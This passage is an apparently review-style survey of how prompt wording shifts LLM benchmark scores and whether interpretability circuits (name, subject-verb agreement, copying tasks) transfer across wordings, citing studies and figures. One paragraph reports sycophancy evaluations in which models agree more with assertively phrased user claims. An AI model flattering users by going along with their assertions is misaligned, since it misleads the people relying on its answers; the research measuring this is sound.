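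A single change also altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. This matters to anyone choosing a model from a leaderboard, though a small shift in scores can reorder models that score similarly.

### What share of the variation comes from wording?

Models get some questions wrong because the questions are hard, however anyone phrases them. Romanou and colleagues separate this from the effect of wording. Let *Y* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then

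Var(*Y*) = Var over questions (average of *Y* over wordings) + average over questions (Var of *Y* over wordings).

The first term is large if some questions are consistently easier than others. The second is large if the same question is right in some wordings and wrong in others. Suppose a model answers three questions in four wordings each:

| Question | Correct answers out of four | Average of *Y* | Variance over wordings |
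|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Half of the twelve answers are correct, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The variance of the three averages is (0.25 + 0.25 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.167, and the average variance over wordings is (0 + 0 + 0.25)/3 ≈ 0.083. Wording therefore accounts for a third of the total variance.

On the real benchmarks, wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most open models and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. Romanou and colleagues treat these shares as upper bounds because they ran each prompt only once, so their method counts any random variation between runs as an effect of wording. The shares also depend on which changes they chose, and harsher typos would raise them.

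Wording can also account for a large share of the variance when it affects very few answers. If a model gets 99 of 100 questions right in every wording, and the last one right in two wordings out of four, its total variance is only about 0.005, but half of that comes from wording. The share is useful for finding out what a benchmark measures once models have nearly mastered it. The number of questions that flip between right and wrong is a better guide to how often wording changes an answer.

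### Is the scoring to blame?

Some of the apparent sensitivity comes from how researchers mark answers. One common method compares the probabilities the model gives to the answer options and counts the most probable as its choice, without using the text the model writes. Another requires an exact string, so a correct answer in an unexpected form counts as wrong.

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared scoring methods such as option probabilities with a language model that judges whether a written answer means the same as the correct one. They gave seven models, including Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same questions in twelve prompt templates. On a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma-2-9B's accuracy across templates was 28 points with option probabilities and 0.5 points with the judge. The average correlation between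 different templates' rankings of the four open models also rose from 0.30 to 0.92 with the judge.

Rule-based scoring can also work if the rules are flexible enough. On a set of maths problems, a program that recognises equivalent expressions gave about as stable a ranking as the judge did. But neither of the two rigid methods is reliably better than the other. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite pattern in the same Gemma model on other tasks. The model's standard deviation across formats was about 16 points with exact matching of its written answers and only 1.5 with option probabilities.

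The objection applies directly to the 2023 results, because Sclar and colleagues scored answers using option probabilities and exact matching. Those answers would have to be marked again to show how much of the 76-point gap remains.

In part of *Brittlebench*, models could reason freely before answering, but the scoring program read only the letter inside an answer tag. When the prompts contained worked examples and quotation marks as padding, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7%, well below chance. Many of its answers probably had no readable tag, and the same problem may explain part of its 21.61-point loss in the table. Claude Opus 4.5 is less likely to have omitted the tag, but Romanou and colleagues don't report a test of this.

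A missing tag is still a change in behaviour, and software that relies on the tag will fail. But interpretability researchers need to explain it differently from a switch to another answer. Before comparing the circuits behind a right answer and one marked wrong, a researcher should check that the model's answer actually changed.

### Steady averages and unsteady answers

Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, using one model per benchmark. For 73% of the questions, the verdict was the same under all twelve templates. The figure was 88% for short factual questions but only 52% for graduate-level science. On the remaining 27% of all questions, the template determined whether the model was right, though Hua and colleagues present the results as evidence that templates have little effect. Random sampling can't explain these differences,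 because the models always chose the most probable next token.

Average accuracy can stay level across paraphrases because gains on some questions offset losses on others. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1's accuracy on one benchmark was 76.3% with the original wording and 73.7% on average over paraphrases, but it answered only 58.5% of the questions correctly in every paraphrase. On a harder benchmark, the figures were 38.3%, 37.4% and 25.0%. Mechanistic explanations usually concern particular answers, so the share of questions answered correctly in every paraphrase is the most relevant figure for them.

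*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger swings. It used a language model to judge the answers, which avoided rigid matching, and tested eight open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on about 20 rewordings of each problem. Microsoft's Phi-4 solved 93.4% of grade-school maths problems in their original wording and 99.2% in at least one wording, but only 38.2% in every wording.

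However, the worst case over 20 attempts is a severe test. If each rewording broke a correct answer 4% of the time, independently of the others, 44% of the correct answers would survive all 20, which is close to the 41% that Phi-4 kept. Mistakes in checking the rewordings would add up in the same way. Thakur and colleagues used a language model to confirm that each rewording had the same answer, and did not compare its decisions with people's. When they used another model for both checking and judging, the average share of problems that went from right to wrong fell from 45.9% to 36.2%.

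The paper's own example raises doubts about whether its rewordings preserve meaning. The original problem states that one book is 5 mm thinner than another, while the rewording that Phi-4 fails asks how much thinner it is. The paper prints the rewording with omissions, so the full version may give the measurement. If it doesn't, Phi-4 was right to reply that it didn't have enough information. The list of permitted rewordings also includes "content removal" and "added ambiguity", which can both change a problem's meaning.

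Replacing words with synonyms can also change what a question tests. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, found that synonym replacement lowered MMLU accuracy by 7.7 points on average across 23 models, while changing the sentence structure lowered it by 1.6. But one of their questions tests whether the model knows Abraham Maslow's term "Hierarchy of needs", and the synonym version changes that correct option to "Ladder of necessities". The 1.6-point drop is therefore probably a better estimate of sensitivity to irrelevant details.

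They also found that larger models lost more accuracy than smaller ones on MMLU but less on reading comprehension. The MMLU result is partly expected, because a small model that scores close to chance has little accuracy to lose.

### Newer models and tests of alignment

Anthropic and OpenAI have replaced Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 with newer models, and tests of recent models are still small. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) studies decisions about whether to protect a living being or an object first. It reworded 262 of its prompts once each and found no statistically reliable shift in four models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro. One of DeepSeek's rates fell from 36.6% to 30.9%, but the uncertainty range for that change runs from a fall of 11.9 points to a rise of 0.8. The test could therefore have missed a moderate effect, and an average over prompts does not show how many individual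 decisions changed.

*Intelligent Multimodal Retrieval and Reasoning for Geospatial Knowledge Discovery* (2026) compares GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 with a specialised search system. Both models did better than the search system on 100 paraphrased questions, whereas the ranking was different in the main test. But the main test used different questions, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the paraphrases, so the change in ranking is weak evidence about the effect of wording.

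Wording can also change the size of the effect researchers are measuring. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) ranks models by how much they gain over a baseline from reasoning step by step. On grade-school maths problems, rewording the baseline instruction reversed the order of 13.2% of model pairs, while rewording the phrase that prompts the reasoning reversed only 1.7%.

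The same difficulty affects alignment evaluations, which test whether models behave as their developers intend. *AfriSyCo* (2026) measures sycophancy, the tendency to go along with what a user says, in prompts with African-language content. Assertive phrasing made models agree more often in all three prompt designs, by 42.5, 28.5 and 20.1 points. In a small test on 48 prompts in Twi, a language of Ghana, paraphrasing cut the rate at which Qwen3-8B chose the suggested answer from 70.8% to 4.2%. A researcher studying this model's sycophancy with only one of the wordings would have found either a strong effect to explain or almost none.

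### Making answers less sensitive

Seleznyov and colleagues compared several remedies for sensitivity to prompt format on eight open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, using 52 tasks. The most successful, batch calibration, averages the log-probability a model gives each answer option over many questions, then subtracts that average from the option's score on each question. If a format makes the model favour "yes" regardless of the question, this removes the bias. Batch calibration reduced the spread in performance between formats in six of the eight models. But it assumes that correct answers are fairly evenly distributed, and when the researchers made one answer correct 90% of the time, its performance fell more than any other method's.

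Fine-tuning the models on differently formatted examples raised accuracy but reduced the spread in only one model. Averaging the probabilities from several formats reduced the spread in four models but lowered accuracy, because a single bad format could distort the average.

The larger models were less sensitive to prompt format. On ten of the tasks, the average spread was 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, compared with 16.1 for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B. On individual tasks, the two larger models' spreads still reached 8 to 10 points. Taking a majority vote over several formats reduced their average spreads to 1.8 and 2.8 points. Voting doesn't change the model, so researchers who want to explain its answer still have to examine each format separately.

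In the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) looks for a remedy in training. In the four models tested, a single wording was rarely the best or the worst for every question. On average, 54% of the variation in results on individual questions came from the combination of a particular wording with a particular question, and using one good template everywhere can't remove it.

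Sadrieh found that when a model is trained on several wordings at once to make its answers more stable, the wordings often produce conflicting updates. For 57% of the parameters, at least two wordings produced changes of opposite sign, and averaging them cancelled about a fifth of the total size of the update. Sadrieh therefore adapted a model-merging method to average, for each parameter, only the changes that share the majority's sign. In models where training adjusted all the parameters, this nearly halved the variation on individual questions, with little loss of accuracy. Simply training on more wordings gave the highest accuracy but did not reliably make individual answers more stable.

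## Does one circuit explain a task across different wordings?

A circuit can fail to carry over to a new wording even when the model's answer stays the same. GPT-2 small might complete both "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a drink to" with "Mary", but use partly different components each time. Researchers can check for this by extracting a circuit from each wording and comparing the edges, or by running a transfer test, which measures a circuit's faithfulness on a kind of prompt that wasn't used to extract it. Circuits have often failed both tests, although many of their attention heads matter for several wordings.

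### Early tests of published circuits

According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 small answers the Mary prompt by discarding the repeated name. That procedure should fail when both names occur twice, but the model still prefers "Mary" on most such prompts. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani and colleagues ran the published circuit on 200 prompts that mention Mary again before John hands over the drink, for example with "Mary was happy". Another 200 prompts also included "Mary sat on a bench", so that "Mary" occurred three times. Faithfulness here is the circuit's average logit difference divided by the model's.

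| Names in the prompt | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" once, "John" twice | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Both twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| "Mary" three times, "John" twice | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit did much better on the new prompts than the model it was supposed to explain, when it should have broken down. The ablation caused this. In the original prompts only "John" occurs twice, so the published circuit has a route to the duplicate-token heads only from the second "John". Running the circuit on its own replaces everything else with averages, including whatever the second "Mary" would have contributed. The S-inhibition heads then steer the name movers away from "John" every time. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary". Nainani and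 colleagues call the isolated circuit's behavior S2 hacking, after their label for the second "John". It doesn't show up on the original prompts, so the original tests missed it.

They then searched for new circuits with Wang and colleagues' method. Both new circuits contain the same 26 heads as the old one. The circuit for two mentions of "Mary" adds 10 edges to the original 110, and the circuit for three mentions adds 20, which gives overlaps of 92% and 85%. Their faithfulness is 0.77 and 0.78. The overlap is high partly because the researchers built the new circuits by adding edges to the old one. But they also measured the effects of the model's other heads, and none was large enough for the head to join the circuit.

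So the original explanation doesn't hold for prompts that repeat both names, even though the model uses the same components. How the model handles these prompts is only partly clear. It performs better when the correct name comes first, and head 2.2, a previous-token head, attends mostly to whichever name appears first.

A circuit can also fail on ordinary prompts from its own template, and an average score won't show this. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which three published circuits did worst. Two were the name and greater-than circuits from GPT-2 small. The third, from a four-layer model, predicts which parameter a piece of Python documentation will describe next. For each task, they paired each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones, ran the circuit on all million pairs, and measured the KL divergence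 between its predictions and the full model's.

| Circuit | Average divergence | 99th percentile | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The name circuit did worst on the prompt "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model's top answer was "Tiffany", while the circuit's was "them". Six of the ten worst pairs of original and corrupted prompts involve a kiss or a necklace, and the researchers suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic. But in all ten pairs, the right answer is a name usually given to women and the corrupted prompt contains only names usually given to men, so gender might explain the failures just as well as romance.

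This test is harsher than the one the circuits originally passed, because the corrupted prompt could mention a different place and object. When the researchers kept these the same, the average divergence for the name circuit fell to 0.59. The divergence for its worst pair was still more than 15 standard deviations above that average. In the worst cases, the circuit predicted the subject's name or a name from the corrupted prompt with high confidence.

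Even in its ten worst cases, the greater-than circuit gave the same top answer as the model. Most of those cases involved years late in the century, such as 1694, where few completions are valid, so almost any loss of sharpness in the prediction has a large effect on the score.

Checking for such failures doesn't take many prompts. By their calculation, about 1,050 independent samples are enough to set an upper bound on the 99th percentile with 95% confidence.

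### A separate circuit for every prompt

Both 2024 tests started with a circuit already extracted from a whole dataset. Wu and colleagues instead extracted a circuit from each prompt. Their main task was subject-verb agreement, in which the model chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are". They used 1,000 prompts from 15 sentence patterns, each with a singular and a plural version.

Their scoring method, conductance, is a small change to EAP-IG. Where EAP-IG multiplies the average slope by the total change in the activation, conductance multiplies each slope by the change in that step alone:

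conductance = Σ_k (slope at step *k*) × (change in the activation during step *k*).

If most of an activation's change happens in one step, the slope at that step gets the most weight. The researchers then chose a circuit size at which faithfulness was, on average, within 0.2 of the ideal value of 1, and measured the edge overlap between every pair of circuits.

In GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits shared many edges within a group but almost none across groups. Noise from working with single prompts can't explain this, because it would have lowered the overlap within groups too. Wu and colleagues also report the same dependence on the template in Pythia-160M, a small open research model, and for the name task. The name-task comparison in GPT-2 small is less reliable, because even circuits with 6,000 edges, about a fifth of the model, missed the faithfulness target.

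Grammar may explain the two groups. In nine of the 15 patterns, the verb agrees with an earlier noun, as in "The book next to the tables", so the model has to carry the grammatical number of "book" across several positions. In the other six, the verb agrees with the noun just before it, as in "The teachers the parent", which could continue "likes are here". The relevant noun is then already at the last position, so no attention head has to bring its number from an earlier one. If the groups follow this division, the low overlap reflects two different tasks that linguists give the same name, and is weaker evidence about the effect of rewording.

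Wu and colleagues also give an example of a circuit that seems to favor the wrong verb form when run on a different prompt. They took the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" and ran it on "The teachers the parent". The circuits for these two prompts have 712 and 754 edges, with an overlap of only 0.13. On the second prompt, the full model gave the right verb form a probability 0.12 higher than the wrong one, but the first prompt's circuit favored the wrong form by 0.22.

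This result may be less dramatic than it sounds, because everything outside the circuit had its value from the corrupted prompt, "The teachers the parents", which calls for a plural verb. A circuit with no effect would therefore also favour the plural. The transfer went fairly well in the other direction, where the circuit from the teachers prompt gave the senators prompt a difference of 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the full model.

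Wu and colleagues conclude from these results that a comprehensive circuit for a task "may be an unattainable goal". A task can take endlessly many forms, and if the model uses different circuits for different templates, nobody can extract them all. They add that when researchers edit a circuit to change how a model does a task, the edit may not work on templates they haven't tried.

The practical warning is sound, but the general conclusion goes beyond the evidence. A task with endless templates may still need only a few circuits. In their own experiment on GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and if most new templates joined an existing group, a handful of circuits could cover the task. Low overlap between circuits also doesn't prove that their computations differ, and Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that such circuits can share one mechanism. Predicting which circuit a new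 prompt will use is a harder problem, and Wu and colleagues say that no principled way to do this exists yet. They suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit in the model.

### Does sparse training merge the circuits?

People can handle all these sentences with one rule, so a model should be able to as well. Wu and colleagues argue that a model with several redundant procedures has compressed its training data poorly, and they looked for a training method that would merge the procedures. They considered sparse training, which sets most of a model's weights to zero, because Gao and colleagues had reported that it makes task circuits smaller. The circuits might shrink because the model has merged the versions for different templates.

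Wu and colleagues tested this on the Python-writing models that Gao and colleagues had released. One task was to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark, and the other depended on whether a line began with "else" or "elif". The table gives the average edge overlap between circuits from different templates of the same task. Every circuit contained about 5.2% of the model's edges.

| Model | Overlap, quotation marks | Overlap, else/elif |
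|---|---|---|
| Dense (ordinary training) | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| 14.8 million nonzero weights | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| 3.7 million | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| 1.9 million | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 million | 0.34 | 0.45 |

Among the sparse models, the overlap between circuits for the quotation-mark templates grew as the number of nonzero weights fell. But the overlap between circuits for the two different tasks grew by a similar amount. This suggests that the model reused its few remaining connections for several tasks, which isn't the same as using one procedure for each task.

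Comparing sparse training with ordinary training is more informative. The dense model in the table is closest in prediction error to the sparse model with 3.7 million nonzero weights. The sparse model's overlap was lower than the dense model's on quotation marks and about the same on the other task. Models that also had a limit on the number of nonzero activations had even lower overlap on quotation marks, between 0.21 and 0.26. Sparse training didn't reduce the number of circuits, though it may make each one easier to read.

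### Tracing why a head attends to a word

Edge overlap shows that two prompts use different connections, but not what information those connections carry. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces the information that makes each attention head attend where it does. Its method, ACC++, needs only one ordinary run of the model, without patching or a corrupted prompt.

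Take a head that attends from "to" to "Mary". Before the softmax function turns scores into attention weights, the head's score for this pair is

score = x_to · Ω x_Mary,

where x_to and x_Mary are the residual streams at the two words and Ω is a matrix that combines the head's query and key weights. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, rewrites Ω as a sum of simpler parts:

score = Σ_k σ_k (x_to · u_k)(v_k · x_Mary).

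Each part pairs a direction u_k in the stream at "to" with a direction v_k in the stream at "Mary", and σ_k is the strength of the pairing. The stream at "to" is the sum of earlier components' outputs at that position, so the score splits into one piece for each combination of an earlier component and a direction. A signal is the part of a component's output that lies along one of these directions.

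To find the signals that matter, ACC++ next uses integrated gradients to rank them by their effect on the attention weight, then removes them one at a time until the weight falls below a threshold. Suppose only two words compete for the head's attention, with invented scores of 3 for "Mary" and 1 for "John". "Mary" then gets an attention weight of 0.88. Removing a signal that adds 2.5 to the score for "Mary" reduces that weight to 0.38. A signal that adds 1 to both scores does not change the weight, because only the difference between scores counts, so ACC++ leaves it out of the circuit.

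The removed signals become the edges of the circuit. ACC++ starts with the components that directly affect the answer's logit and repeats the procedure for each attention head it reaches. It does the same on the other side, for signals in the stream at "Mary". On the name task in GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits have 154 edges on average, compared with 639 for an earlier version of the method.

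Franco and colleagues used a set of prompts with 15 wordings and both orders of names. They traced a circuit for each prompt the model got right, then grouped the circuits by similarity. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into two clusters by name order, one for prompts like "Mary and John … John gave" and the other for prompts like "John and Mary … John gave". The wording of the sentence made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed many small clusters that followed surface wording, such as whether the sentence opened with "While" or "Then", even though this has no bearing on the answer.

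The signals help explain the split in GPT-2 small. Name mover 9.9 belongs to both circuits, but the signals that reach it at the last word point in roughly opposite directions in the two circuits. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the correct name, "Kelly", comes second. Four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that the researchers label "second item in a parallel pair", head 8.6 writes a matching signal at "to", and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the two signals match. When the correct name comes first, the "second item" signal would pick out the wrong person, and head 9.9 relies on vaguer cues about repeated structure. A list of the heads in each circuit would not show this difference.

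This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that the S-inhibition heads mainly signal a position. The labels are less certain. A language model wrote each label after reading texts in which the signal was strong, and another check tested whether the label fitted those texts better than random ones. In GPT-2 small, 63% of the signals passed, but in the larger Gemma-2 2B only 31% did.

Franco and colleagues found a similar pattern when they translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese for a multilingual model, mGPT. Many components were the same in every language, but the signals often differed. The circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. Closely related languages had more similar circuits, though this result is at most suggestive because it rests on only six pairs of languages.

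In this method, two circuits share an edge only if the same component sends information along the same direction. This is stricter than ordinary edge overlap, so it makes circuits look more different. ACC++ also doesn't trace what caused an MLP layer to write a signal, so the circuits omit those causes. The clusters don't show whether a circuit from one name order would be faithful on the other, which requires a transfer test.

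### How often do circuits transfer?

Rai and colleagues ran transfer tests on a larger scale. Their circuit from an equal mixture of addition and box questions had already shown that a circuit can score well on faithfulness while containing two mechanisms. Of that circuit's edges, 55% appeared only in the circuit for boxes, 15% only in the one for addition, 28% in both and 2% in neither, so the extraction had mostly combined the two circuits. Across the other pairs of tasks, models and extraction methods, between 88% and 99% of a mixed circuit's edges were also in at least one of the separate circuits.

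If this can happen with two tasks, it can happen with two versions of one task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 versions of four tasks. The tasks were the name task, the box task, addition, and continuing a repeated sequence of tokens. The versions differed in complexity (two people or three), syntax (active or passive) or subject matter (names or single letters). The researchers extracted a circuit from each version with EAP-IG, keeping the top 5% of edges, and ran it on the others. For versions *i* and *j*, the shortfall is

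Δ(*i*→*j*) = (faithfulness of *j*'s circuit on *j*) − (faithfulness of *i*'s circuit on *j*).

They counted a transfer as a failure if the shortfall exceeded the variation they expected from the choice of test prompts. The table covers GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Task | Transferred both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 3 | 14 | 4 |
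| Boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All 136 pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

One-way transfer was by far the most common result. It could mean that one version's mechanism includes the other's. In Llama, for example, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for two, but a circuit for adding two didn't work for three. It could also mean that two different mechanisms partly overlap. The seven pairs where transfer failed in both directions are the strongest evidence for separate mechanisms. They came from the name task in all three models and from the box task in the two larger ones.

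Circuits transferred only slightly better in larger models on the name task, the one non-trivial task that all three models could do. Of seven pairs of versions, circuits transferred both ways for none in GPT-2 small, one in Llama and two in Qwen.

Some circuits were much less faithful on other versions of the same task. In the box task, the prompt lists several objects and their boxes, then asks about one of them. Qwen's circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The edge overlap between two positions' circuits also fell steadily as the positions got farther apart, from 0.60–0.76 for neighbouring positions to 0.41 for the first and eighth.

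Over all the pairs, however, overlap was a poor guide to transfer. Median edge overlap was 0.45 for pairs that failed in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way, and 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, so comparing edges alone couldn't have distinguished one-way from two-way transfer.

Three quarters of the pairs come from the box task, so the overall rate mostly describes that task. Any shortfall larger than the noise also counts as a failure, so a reliable drop from 0.95 to 0.85 would count the same as a collapse. Most importantly, many of the versions change more than wording. Adding a third person or a third number makes a problem harder, and a model may well need extra components to solve it. The figure of 43 out of 136 therefore doesn't estimate how often a circuit survives a change of punctuation or phrasing, but it does show that researchers can't assume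 one circuit per task.

### Grouping prompts before extracting circuits

Rai and colleagues propose to sort the prompts first and extract a circuit from each group. They call this data-driven circuit discovery. The sorting can use any method, and theirs works like this:

1. Score every edge on each prompt separately, as EAP-IG does anyway before it averages.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score, and record every edge as in or out.
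3. Compress each of these long lists to 20 numbers and use a standard clustering algorithm to group prompts with similar lists.
4. Run the usual extraction on each group.

The method easily separated different tasks. Given a mixture of name prompts and repeated sequences for GPT-2 small, it formed seven groups, each with prompts from only one task. Circuits from the name groups were close to useless on the sequences, and vice versa. When the researchers formed groups at random, every circuit worked about equally well on both tasks, because each contained two mechanisms.

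Separating versions of one task was harder. The researchers tested all 136 pairs, starting with the seven that had failed to transfer in either direction. For these seven, the method put all of the name prompts and 87 to 99% of the box prompts into groups dominated by a single version, compared with 50% for random groups. The circuits were divided less clearly, with different circuits clearly covering different versions in four of the seven cases and a weak pattern in a fifth. Random groups showed a division in two cases. For pairs that had transferred in at least one direction, the method did not consistently do better than random grouping.

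The researchers also had to set the number of groups themselves, matching it to the versions they had written, because the automatic rule split the smaller datasets into too many groups. Someone with a real collection of prompts wouldn't know that number. Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses to test, and they leave open how to assign a new prompt to a group or describe a group whose members have nothing obvious in common. Still, the grouping keeps information that averaging loses, and it works with existing extraction methods.

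Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, take nearly the opposite approach and deliberately average over wordings. For each task, they use 100 sentences with five paraphrases each. For every paraphrase, they compute the gradient of the task's loss with respect to the model's parameters, which shows how a small change in each parameter would affect performance. They then average each sentence's five gradients, assuming that the task's contribution is the same in all five and the wording's contribution mostly cancels out. Within each layer, they find the few directions shared by the averaged gradients across sentences, and rank attention heads and MLP matrices by how much they contribute to those directions.

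On six tasks in GPT-2 small, the method's rankings were about as good as those of EAP and EAP-IG, or better, without needing corrupted prompts. On the name task, its ten highest-ranked heads all belong to Wang and colleagues' circuit. But the rankings were scored on the usual clean and corrupted prompts, so the scores don't show that two sets of paraphrases would lead to the same circuit. If a model handled some paraphrases with one mechanism and the rest with another, the average would combine them, just as EAP-IG combined addition with boxes.

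Zhang and colleagues also found nine heads in the first three layers of GPT-2 small that mattered for all 12 tasks they studied, while the specialised heads were mostly in layers 7 to 11. Some of the overlap between any two circuits probably comes from such general-purpose heads, and researchers can learn little from that part about how the model does either task.

### Circuits that did carry over

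In Rai and colleagues' experiments on three models, circuits transferred in both directions for all nine pairs of repeated-sequence prompts. Continuing a repeated sequence requires only finding an earlier match and copying what came next, so different versions of the task may seldom need different components.

*RESCUE* (2026) studies harder tasks, looking for circuits behind recurring reasoning errors and ablating them to improve the model's answers. To check that a circuit wasn't tied to particular words, the researchers rephrased 100 problems for each type of error and ablated the circuit they had found on the original wording, without adjusting it. Accuracy rose in all ten combinations of model and error type, by 8 to 66 percentage points. The average gain was 15 points for Qwen3-8B and 46 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These gains show that the ablated components contribute to the error in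 both wordings, though other components could still differ.

The most detailed example concerns subject-verb agreement, the same task on which Wu and colleagues found almost no overlap. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, 2026) found a circuit of just 18 neurons and one attention head in Pythia-1B, using only prompts such as "The key to the cabinet". Ten neurons at "key" process whether the subject is singular or plural, the attention head (13.7) carries this information to the last word, and eight neurons there influence the choice of verb.

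Yao and colleagues tested the circuit in two ways, both based on the log-probability of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one. In the intact model this gap was 3.48. Replacing the circuit's activations with averages reduced it to 0.76, so the circuit's necessity is (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 78%. Replacing the activations with their values from "The keys to the cabinet" changed the gap to −2.29. Changing the word in the prompt would have changed it to −3.48, so the circuit's sufficiency is (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) = 83%. They then repeated both tests on other kinds of sentence.

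| Sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase after the subject (used to find the circuit) | 78% | 83% |
| Relative clause in which the subject acts | 86% | 89% |
| Relative clause in which the subject is acted on | 76% | 80% |
| Nothing between subject and verb | 67% | 78% |
| Natural sentences from WikiText | 73% | 82% |

The result on natural sentences is especially useful because those sentences didn't come from a template. It is consistent with Wu and colleagues' findings, because the two groups ran different tests. Yao and colleagues changed the circuit's activations and left the rest of the model running, whereas Wu and colleagues ran each circuit with everything else ablated, which is a much more demanding test. A circuit can matter in every kind of sentence without being enough on its own in any of them. Yao and colleagues report that other parts of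 Pythia-1B also carry information about the subject.

The weakest result also fits the grammatical explanation for Wu and colleagues' two groups. It came from sentences in which the subject comes right before the verb and the model doesn't have to carry any information across positions. Activations from these sentences also worked poorly as replacements in the other kinds of sentences.

The circuit held under most of the other changes that Yao and colleagues tried, including new nouns and verbs, but it failed when they added an adverb at the end of the prompt. An adverb there doesn't affect whether the verb should be singular or plural, and the circuit hadn't failed with relative clauses, which alter the sentence far more. The size of a change in wording is evidently a poor guide to whether a circuit will still explain the answer.

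## Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

Low overlap between two circuits may mean that a model does one task in two ways, or that the search kept different parts of the model for reasons unrelated to the computation. To find out which, Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words in the prompt were. The circuits differed, but most of the researchers' other tests suggest a single mechanism.

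### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Each prompt is a sequence of random words, with five words, a sixth, ten unrelated ones, and then the first five again. The model should continue with the sixth word. The task requires no grammar or factual knowledge, and the rule is the same whatever the words are. In the corrupted prompts, other random words replace the repeated five, so the model has no pattern to continue.

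Pythia's training text is public, so Bayat Makou and colleagues could count how often each word occurs in it. They sorted words into four frequency bands, matched for word length, and added a control condition that drew on all four bands in proportion to how common the words are. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using three fresh samples of prompts for each of the five conditions, which gave 75 circuits. The four larger models predicted the right word at least 92.9% of the time in every band. Pythia-70M did so only 30 to 67% of the time, so its results are less reliable.

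Word frequency affected the circuits. In all five models, circuits from the same frequency band shared slightly but statistically reliably more edges than circuits from different bands. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were also bigger. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on the more common words, while circuits from the two more common bands were only 71.7% accurate on the rarer words. From these results alone, a researcher could have reported separate mechanisms for rare and common words.

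But circuits from the same band also differed a great deal. In Pythia-1.4B, their average overlap was 0.385, compared with 0.366 for circuits from different bands, so most of the difference between circuits was unrelated to word frequency.

### Do the extra edges help only their own band?

If the model has a separate mechanism for rare words, the edges found only in the rare-word circuit should mainly improve accuracy on rare words. To test this, the researchers started with the edges shared by all five conditions, added the edges specific to one band, and measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the others.

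| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on own band (points) | Gain on other bands (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 12.2 | 9.9 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 75.6 | 73.3 |

The supposedly specialised edges helped the other bands almost as much as their own. Adding an equal number of random edges gave a gain of only 1 to 3 points, so the improvement didn't come simply from making the circuit bigger. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this mismatch phantom specialization.

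The edges common to all five conditions were not enough on their own, reaching only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy in Pythia-1.4B. But the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap to the full circuits' accuracy in every model above 70M parameters. Whatever these larger cores compute is therefore not specific to one band.

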